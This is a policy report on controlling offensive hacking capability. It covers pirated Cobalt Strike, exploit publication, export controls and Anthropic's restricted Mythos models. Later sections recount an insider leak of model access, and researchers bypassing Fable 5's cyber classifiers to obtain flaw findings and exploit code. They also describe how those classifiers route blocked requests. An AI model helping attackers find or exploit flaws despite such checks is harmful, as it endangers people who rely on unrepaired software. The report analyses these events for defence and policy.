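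Many attackers who had used Cobalt Strike probably switched to Sliver in 2026. The total number of malicious servers fell by 30% in the first half of that year. If Cobalt Strike and Sliver had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 2,410 Cobalt Strike servers and 1,330 Sliver servers. Spamhaus instead found 1,300 fewer Cobalt Strike servers than that and almost 1,700 more Sliver servers, so Sliver's growth was large enough to replace everything Cobalt Strike lost beyond the general decline. But Spamhaus's figures do not identify who runs each server, so some of Sliver's new users may never have used Cobalt Strike.

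In the earlier fall, by contrast, Sliver servers declined along with Cobalt Strike servers, which fell by 41% in the first half of 2024. The three tools' combined share of all malicious control servers dropped from 43% to 29%, and it has stayed between 27% and 33% since. The campaign may therefore have reduced attackers' use of testing tools in its first year or so, but when Cobalt Strike declined later, attackers mostly switched to other testing tools.

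Other researchers' counts are a reason for caution about all of this. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike's share of testing-tool servers fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because the company had started tracking more tools. RedGuard replaced Sliver in fifth place in its ranking that year, while Spamhaus saw Sliver grow almost fourfold. Recorded Future also thinks most of these tools have both honest and criminal users, so some of the servers it counted may belong to security testers.

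Attackers could also turn to other pirated products. Brute Ratel, a commercial rival of Cobalt Strike, came out in 2020, and by 2022 a pirated version had appeared on criminal forums.

### Tools that anyone can download

Anyone can download Metasploit and Sliver without being vetted, and their licences let people copy and change them. The copyright claims that Microsoft and Fortra made against pirates would therefore do little against criminals who use Sliver, though police can still seize the criminals' servers.

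Security specialists have argued for years about whether to publish such tools. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020), critics say publication lets attackers outsource their development work, while supporters say the tools teach newcomers and let defenders test their protection against new techniques. *VB2020*, from Intezer, the presenter's security company, adds that the industry is short of trained people, but says there is very little evidence for either view. The researcher mapped which hacking groups used which free tools and found that a growing number relied on published software. This is good evidence that attackers like the tools, but it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without them.

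The evidence is better for proof-of-concept code, which researchers often publish by adding it to a testing tool. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* (2021) used records of flaws and repairs from nearly 500 organisations to test whether early publication leads to earlier detection of attacks, which would help defenders, or to earlier attacks. When the code came out before the fix, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, according to Cyentia's summary of the study, which concluded that the practice harms defenders.

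Publication may not have caused all of that difference. Researchers are more likely to write exploit code for serious flaws, which attackers would also want to use quickly, and they sometimes publish because attacks have already begun. The finding is still a good reason to wait for a fix before publishing, as coordinated disclosure usually requires. It is much weaker evidence against publishing code after the fix, or against general tools such as Sliver.

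The delay is often very short. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites Householder and colleagues, who analysed 75,807 flaws and found public attack code for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. Half of that code appeared within two days, but some took far longer, which raised the average to 91 days. The paper also cites an older study by Bilge and Dumitras, which followed 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were disclosed. Attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. That increase reflects disclosure in general, including the announcement itself, so it is weak evidence of how much working code adds.

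Published code is also only loosely connected to real attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that much of the published code never appears in an attack, and that many attacks rely on unpublished code. The connection may weaken further now that attackers can use AI to write their own code quickly.

### The 2013 export control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree which weapons and dual-use goods should require an export licence. Each member puts the agreed list into its own law. The group once dealt mainly with conventional weapons and equipment such as advanced radar. In 2013 its 41 members added systems for delivering and controlling "intrusion software", and the technology for developing such software, according to an article in The Hill by someone who later helped revise the text. The members were mostly worried about companies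 selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

The US Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015 and received many objections. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the security companies Symantec and FireEye thought the definition of intrusion software was broad enough to include ordinary protective products, which also modify how other programs run. The control on technology would have covered proof-of-concept code and programs that search for flaws automatically. Many commenters feared that it would discourage honest research worldwide and so weaken American security, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*.

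Researchers objected most strongly to the control's effect on reports of software flaws. These reports often include working code, so a researcher would have needed a licence to send one privately to a foreign company that could fix the flaw. Published information was exempt, so the researcher could have posted the same details without a licence, where any attacker could read them. American export rules had the same perverse effect on the bird flu papers in 2012.

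People who respond to attacks faced a similar problem, because they often need to send colleagues abroad a copy of the attacker's software within hours. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) pointed out that the original wording could have made it harder to share the tools criminals use to control networks of hacked computers. Investigators need to study these tools before they can shut the networks down.

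The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in flaw disclosure, joined the negotiations. In December 2017 the members agreed that sharing technology for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response would not require a licence. The exemption covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it, or analysing it with them. It does not cover the hacking systems themselves, so a company that exports one may still need a licence.

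The exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange, not on who receives the information. This is sensible because researchers need to send warnings quickly and cannot investigate every company first. But under China's 2021 reporting rule, a foreign researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese software maker may also be informing the Chinese government.

### What the control has achieved

The United States did not put the control into effect until March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar's members agreed on it. *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, gives guidance on how the rule treats disclosure and incident response.

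No public study appears to have measured whether the export control has kept hacking tools from anyone. The control may have made some companies more careful about their customers, and a government can use it to block a particular sale. The exemptions seem to have removed the main threat to reporting security flaws, although researchers without a lawyer may still find the rules hard to follow.

The control was never likely to do much about criminals' use of testing tools. Wassenaar's rules do not apply to software freely available to the public, so anyone can export Sliver or the free version of Metasploit. Criminals also trade pirated copies of Cobalt Strike without applying for export licences. Microsoft saw hackers from China, Iran, Vietnam and Russia using those copies, and of these four countries only Russia is a member of Wassenaar.

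### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began a broader effort in 2024, called the Pall Mall Process, which covers commercial products and services for breaking into devices and networks, including spyware and hackers for hire. According to Lawfare, its organisers hope to change how suppliers behave rather than only controlling exports.

In April 2025 France and the UK held a conference in Paris with 45 states and international organisations, according to the French foreign ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The conference produced a non-binding code, which the UK government published as *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). It recommends policies for how governments regulate the hacking industry, buy from it and use its products. Just Security's *One Step Forward?* counted 21 initial signatories, and Lawfare later put the number at 25. Belgium had joined by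 October 2025, according to the UK government.

Governments that sign can still do a lot without a treaty, because they are some of the industry's largest customers. If enough of them refused to buy from companies that also supplied criminals or repressive states, those companies would lose important business. Martin (2025), in *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances*, reported that participants doubted whether the industry would cooperate. Fortra has joined, but it already vets its buyers and so has little to change. The organisers have since consulted companies and researchers on a second code for the industry, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools*.

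Neither code would take pirated copies away from the criminals who already have them. The process could do more about new commercial products if suppliers agreed to design them so that stolen copies stopped working.

### How much the tools added to attackers' abilities

Attackers obtained Cobalt Strike and used it in real attacks. No one has established anything comparable about the bird flu papers or the Wuhan grants. The tool was also clearly useful to attackers. The National Crime Agency says criminals needed little skill or money to use pirated copies, partly because the legal version comes with training guides and videos.

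It is much harder to say what the attackers would have done without it. Metasploit was free throughout this period, and the growth of Sliver in 2026 suggests that many attackers can change tools within months. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* notes that investigators often find the most capable hacking groups using public tools. Investigators cannot tell whether such a group has set aside its own software or never had any. The benefit to these groups could therefore range from a little saved effort to an ability they lacked.

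Inexperienced criminals probably gained more, especially in the 2010s, when there were fewer good free tools. Suppose pirated copies played a part in all 68 healthcare attacks that Microsoft counted, and that four in five of those attacks would have happened anyway with another tool. The copies would then account for about 14 additional attacks. Nobody has measured the true proportion, and it could be much higher or lower.

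Cobalt Strike's owners sold it to vetted defenders, but it spread mostly through piracy and resale, which is closer to theft than to a capability leak. The free tools are a clearer case of a leak, because their developers released them to everyone to improve security, and attackers used them too. Stricter checks on buyers would have prevented little of the misuse in either case, since most of the attackers seem never to have been customers.

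## Project Glasswing: lending a hacking-capable AI model to defenders

A buyer of Cobalt Strike receives a copy of the program, which criminals can steal. In April 2026 Anthropic instead kept Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on servers that it or its cloud partners ran. It did not release the model to the general public, but let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws. This scheme, Project Glasswing, grew to about 200 organisations by June. In October Anthropic merged it into a larger programme that gives vetted security specialists fuller use of several models.

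### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably stop customers from using the model for attacks, and it expected other developers to build similar models before long. It therefore offered defenders a head start through free use of the model, worth up to $100 million. It also gave $4 million to groups that protect open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

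Anthropic picked the members. It began with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before using the model.

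Choosing members by the damage an attack could do is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, since a fix at one large supplier protects all its customers. But it leaves out smaller organisations, such as a local hospital that runs its own unusual software. Many organisations wanted to join, and some lobbied Anthropic for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

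Anthropic published fuller criteria in October in *Cyber Verification Program*. The company considers what an applicant does, whether Anthropic can confirm the applicant's identity, whether someone might divert the capability, and whether anyone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The criteria don't mention any country, but a firm subject to China's 2017 intelligence law would presumably struggle to meet the one on compulsion.

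### The model, the flaws and the tools

A member of Glasswing has three different things that it could pass on, and each is dangerous in its own way.

| What a member could pass on | Main danger | Can Anthropic take it back? | When the danger passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Someone searches other people's software for flaws | Yes, by closing the account | When freely available models can do the same |
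| A list of flaws | Someone attacks before the repair | No | When users have installed the repairs |
| Methods and tools | Someone gets more out of any model, including a public one | No | When equally good tools are freely available |

Anthropic and the project's members wrote tools for use with the model: reusable instructions, a program that organises a search and sorts the results, and another that works out which parts of a system an attacker would probably target. These tools also work with Anthropic's public models. The company began giving them to qualifying customers on request in May, according to its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

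A leaked list of flaws would be more urgent, but a leaked tool could stay useful for longer because fixing the flaws would not make it obsolete. The more Glasswing's success came from well-organised searching rather than from the model, the more the tool would help an attacker. If older models could already find most of the same flaws, someone with the tool and a public model could repeat much of the work.

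### Permission to warn outsiders

At first members had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said some members had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about publicity. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that a large hospital or utility could not warn smaller ones that relied on similar software. His letter, reprinted in the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), also asked OpenAI to let members of its own programme share what they found.

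Anthropic announced new terms for Project Glasswing members on 18 May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that members could now share their findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they still followed the usual norms of coordinated disclosure. They could also share tools, working methods and code at their own discretion.

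The change makes good sense for flaws, because two hospitals that run the same program have the same flaw, and secrecy protects neither of them. It is harder to judge for tools, because disclosure norms usually set a waiting period that ends with a repair. Tools have no repair to wait for, so the norms give a member little guidance on when it can safely share one.

Critics outside the programme still objected to the whole arrangement because, according to The Next Web, it let 40 to 50 organisations see their own weaknesses before everyone else did. Outsiders could now learn of more findings, but only if a member chose to tell them.

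### Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them

In the first month, about 50 members found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the members had repaired.

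Information about open-source software is much better, because Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and published what happened next. The table shows its May figures for serious flaws beside those on its public dashboard on 2 November. The November figures cover flaws of every severity and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | Serious flaws, 22 May | All flaws, 2 November |
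|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude reported | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by specialists | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 | 629 |

Specialists confirmed more than 90% of the flaws they checked, although in May they agreed that a flaw was serious in only 62% of cases. Maintainers had repaired 14% of the reported flaws in the May column and 12% in the November column. In May Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because most maintainers had only just received their reports. Repair may not have slowed, since the two columns count different things and Anthropic kept sending new reports, but it still lagged behind reporting.

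The true backlog is somewhat smaller than the table implies. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. It can also miss repairs that maintainers do not announce. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company had also found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Even if a tenth of the unchecked reports were wrong, more than 4,000 reported flaws would have no known repair. If all 629 repairs came in the seven months after the April announcement, maintainers were repairing about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, repairing the rest would take roughly four years.

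The main shortage is of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, though this presumably excludes those not yet repaired. Companies can move faster on code they own. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a product that then used one of Anthropic's public models, repaired more than 2,100 flaws.

Because flaws are repaired slowly, a list of them is dangerous if it leaks. Anyone who gets the list can skip the search and start with flaws that specialists have already confirmed and ranked. On 22 May Anthropic knew of 455 serious flaws that it had reported but not seen repaired, and another 827 that it had confirmed but not yet reported to the people who could fix them.

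Such a list grows longer when repairs are slower. If specialists confirm 500 flaws a month and each takes one month to repair, a stolen list would contain about 500 usable flaws. If repairs take six months, it would contain about 3,000. As with Microsoft's monthly fixes, the danger lasts until users have installed the repair.

To limit what its public ledger reveals, Anthropic lists each flaw as a code calculated from the flaw's details until the disclosure period ends. Nobody can turn the code back into the details, but Anthropic can later publish them and use the code to prove that it had not changed them. This protects the details well but leaves outsiders with little to check. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, complained in June that the ledger had listed only 27 repaired flaws since its launch nearly three weeks earlier.

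There is no public sign that an attacker has obtained a list from Glasswing. Attackers may not need one if they can run a similar search themselves. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop cited a warning from three security organisations that defenders would probably be overwhelmed in the near term, because attackers with AI could find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

### How much better the model was

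In June, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one.

The evidence for exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one score and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Some earlier comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because the testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were too easy to show a difference.

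The improvement in finding flaws was less certain. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for much of the work, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

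Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, the model raised fewer false alarms than older models and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves human specialists a lot of time.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a capability trend that was already rising quickly. In controlled tests, the model carried out multi-stage attacks that would have taken professionals days. An outsider who gained access to it would therefore probably have got more help in exploiting flaws than in finding them, and would have benefited most if they also had a list of flaws.

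### Use by people outside the group

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that they were a handful of people in a private online chat group, including an outside contractor for Anthropic. They had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published later in April. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome, and no other case of unauthorised access seems to be public.

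If the report is right, a model with clear offensive value reached people whom Anthropic had not approved, when they could not get anything equally good elsewhere. The incident is closer to a breach by an insider than to a capability leak from a member. It also weakens the main argument for keeping a model on the developer's servers, which is that the developer can cut off misuse.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought such a breach was bound to happen because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Even if 3,000 people each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would is about 95%. Lindner also inferred that China already had the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach.

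Anthropic now allows each organisation at most 25 approved users at its highest level of access, which existing Glasswing members are joining. This limit reduces the risk from each member, but 200 organisations could still have 5,000 users in total.

### Claude Fable 5 and the export order

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a somewhat stronger successor, to a small number of Glasswing members, and released Fable 5, its safeguarded version, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release.

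Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still reach only harmless material. As with biology questions, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous tasks and keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

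On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several flaws for them and, in one case, written code that demonstrated an exploit.

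Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 100 security specialists made a similar point in a letter to the government. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

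The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. If attackers could get the same help from a downloadable model, the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers. A pause of a few days would have been easier to justify, because at first nobody could rule out that the bypass reached the model's more dangerous abilities.

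### Allies waiting for approval

The order also made foreign members dependent on the US government. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, while Cisco and the American industrial security firm Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating for its foreign partners four days later, and in October it said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad.

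Governments have good reason to want the model, because a government that can test its own systems with it is safer than an ally that cannot. A US official told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws in classified American systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said it had broken into almost all of them within hours. The NSA declined to comment.

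But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it could presumably use such a model for that too. Anthropic's caution about intelligence customers is therefore reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with giving the US government a say in who else gets access. An ally without access has to trust both the company and Washington to pass on warnings. Some foreign officials have asked for briefings instead. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, on weaknesses in the financial system.

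### Checked applicants and OpenAI's programme

In August Anthropic began offering some customers the model's output without letting them instruct it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a suggested repair but have no way to ask for an exploit. Microsoft had similarly replaced attack code with written descriptions for some partners in 2025. A description of a flaw still helps an attacker until the flaw is fixed, so Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns.

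Since October, organisations have also been able to apply for direct use instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
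| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised rehearsals of attacks, developing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work, whereas in April Anthropic admitted only organisations it had chosen. The checks are strictest where a user could do the most damage, much as in the proposals for vetted access to biology tools.

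OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets researchers and organisations before giving them its more capable security models. On 30 April, OpenAI restricted one of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). About a week earlier, Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

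The two companies differed more over their general models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, and sceptics point out that no cyber catastrophe followed. This is some evidence that a public release with safeguards can be tolerable. But GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at exploiting flaws, so its release is weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview would have done without safeguards.

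### How many months the restriction buys

Withholding a model gives defenders time only until someone else releases an equally capable one. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's figure implies that a developer keeping to the previous trend would reach the level of Mythos Preview about seven months after April. The Singapore Consensus's figure for how long downloadable models usually lag gives a third estimate of that time.

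| Basis of the estimate | Counted from | When others would catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast, 6 to 12 months | 2 June 2026 | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Epoch AI's lead over the trend, 3 to 13 months | 7 April 2026 | July 2026 to May 2027, with November 2026 as the central estimate |
| Usual lag of downloadable models, 3 to 12 months | 7 April 2026 | July 2026 to April 2027 |

The estimate in the last row may be too early, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. If downloadable models follow the trend with their usual delay, they would reach Mythos Preview's level between February and November 2027. All these dates are for matching the model's overall ability or its skill at exploiting flaws. Its lead in finding flaws may have been much shorter, since older models were already good at that.

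Anthropic also shortened the restriction by putting a model of the same class on general sale after nine weeks, with safeguards. In October it described Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a Mythos model, as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Access to Mythos Preview is therefore probably much less useful to an attacker in December 2026 than it was in April.

How much defenders gained from those months depends on how many flaws they repaired. By early November, 629 flaws in open-source software were known to have been repaired, and thousands of reports were outstanding. The members may have made far more repairs themselves, but Anthropic has not published a total. Extra months would help more if maintainers had the staff to use them, which is a good argument for the $35 million in credits that Anthropic set aside in August for securing open-source software.

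## AI safety research and testing shared between rival states

Even American allies had to wait for the US government to approve their access to Mythos 5, so China is very unlikely to get such a model to test. But in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests could make both countries safer, but it could also help a rival, because learning how to find a model's dangerous abilities teaches a government something about how to use them.

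### What a test can teach a rival

An engineered disease or computer worm would not stop at the border of the country whose AI model helped make it. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, so weak safeguards on those models endanger Americans too. A criminal could also use an American model to attack Chinese hospitals. By testing models together, two countries may find problems that one would miss. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) think international cooperation is especially useful for testing in several languages.

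Tests of whether a chatbot could help with a biological weapon are much harder to share than tests for problems such as false statements. Specialists have to write questions about the steps where an attacker would most need help, and anyone who reads the questions learns which steps those are, even without the answers.

Testers also need skill in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. A model's first attempt often understates its ability, so testers try different instructions, add tools or allow more attempts. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. Sharing a new technique of this kind cannot be undone, and it may improve every model the other side owns.

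A good test also helps someone trying to build a dangerous model, because it gives them a score to improve. Without one, they might not know which changes had made the model more dangerous.

### Four risks and four kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues, writing in April 2025, identified four risks for a state that works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may advance the global frontier, making the most capable models anywhere more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful.
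- It may help the rival more than the state itself, which matters most to a country that is ahead.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. Two states could hardly study how AI might attack their power grids without discussing the weaknesses of those grids.
- It may give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in a jointly built system or misusing shared computers.

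They then rated four kinds of cooperation against these risks.

| Kind of cooperation | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Joint infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
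| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification did well because it mostly checks a claim one side has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The states can agree beforehand what the checkers may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still carries some risk, since an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems. A partner might also build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification system. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

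Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an incident or for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They got the lowest ratings because writing them mostly means organising existing knowledge and doesn't require access to anyone else's model. States may still try to shape a standard to favour their own companies, but this is more a commercial problem than a security one.

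Joint infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although sharing the cluster would make such training harder to hide. Evaluations are also riskier, particularly in biology and hacking, because of what the testers need to know.

Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on expert judgement rather than measurement. They did not count past leaks or define how much harm "moderate" means. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have judged the risks to its own country differently. The gaps between the ratings are small, and Bucknall and colleagues state that they do not advise against joint infrastructure or evaluations.

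Each rating covers too wide a range of work to be a good guide to any particular project. "Evaluations" includes both testing whether a chatbot invents facts, which would give a rival almost nothing, and testing whether it can help with a pathogen. The paper also came out a year before Mythos Preview. A rating of "moderate" now looks too low for a joint test that runs a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview on real programs, because a partner could come away with a list of unrepaired flaws.

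### Sharing the lock on a nuclear weapon

Rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues cite permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Preventing a rogue Soviet officer from starting a war also protected Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

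The devices also did little to make a Soviet bomb more powerful. They may have had some indirect military value, since a state that trusts its locks can more safely send weapons to distant units. AI safety work can have a similar side effect, because better safeguards may lead a developer to release or use a powerful model sooner.

This precedent supports sharing safeguards more than tests, because an engineer can describe a lock without describing the bomb, while it is hard to explain a test for biological danger without revealing the danger. The closest AI equivalents of such a lock are probably protections for model weights and methods of keeping models under human control. Even there, Bucknall and colleagues would share only general standards, because details of a working security system might show a rival how to break into it.

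### What the safety institutes have shared

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of them. China was not a founding member. The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The test covered the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues report that the testers used two existing software platforms, one from the British institute and one from a Singaporean foundation. Further exercises in 2025 covered more languages and AI agents, including some cybersecurity tasks.

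The first test disclosed very little. The model was already public, so no member had to give the others access to its own systems, and anyone could download the testing software. The members mainly learned how to get comparable results from the same test, which takes care because small differences in wording or settings can change a model's score.

The American and British institutes went further in December 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. They ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. OpenAI received the findings before release, while the public got an overview with selected results. Rivals would find this sort of test the most useful and the most dangerous to share, but the United States and Britain are close allies with a long history of exchanging intelligence.

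No capability leak from these exercises is publicly known. That is weak evidence that rivals could cooperate without leaks, because the partners were mostly friendly and the joint tests avoided the most sensitive material.

Governments can also test some of a rival's models without cooperating. In 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Joint testing is more useful for closed models, particularly those a company uses only internally, but these are also the models a government would least want a rival to examine.

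### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated on AI much more than their governments have. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

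The Trump administration revived the official talks in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The two governments agree in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety |
| September | First AI dialogue, during trade negotiations in the United States |
| 26 September | Both governments announce a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
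| Mid-December | Next planned meeting of the two presidents, in Miami |

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their arrangements for economic and trade consultation, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This may keep the talks going while trade relations are good, but a quarrel over tariffs or computer chips could disrupt them.

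The September agreement had few details. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the Chinese statement on the summit as a single page. The two governments planned another round for November, but neither appears to have said whether it took place separately from the presidents' meeting. They don't seem to have published any joint test, testing method or definition of an incident.

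The definition matters because an incident report can itself spread offensive capability. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards and used the model to attack a bank. A warning would help American developers look for the same weakness. A full account of the method would help them more, but it would also show American intelligence agencies how to use it. Coordinated disclosure would not solve this problem, because the government receiving the report may be both a defender and an attacker.

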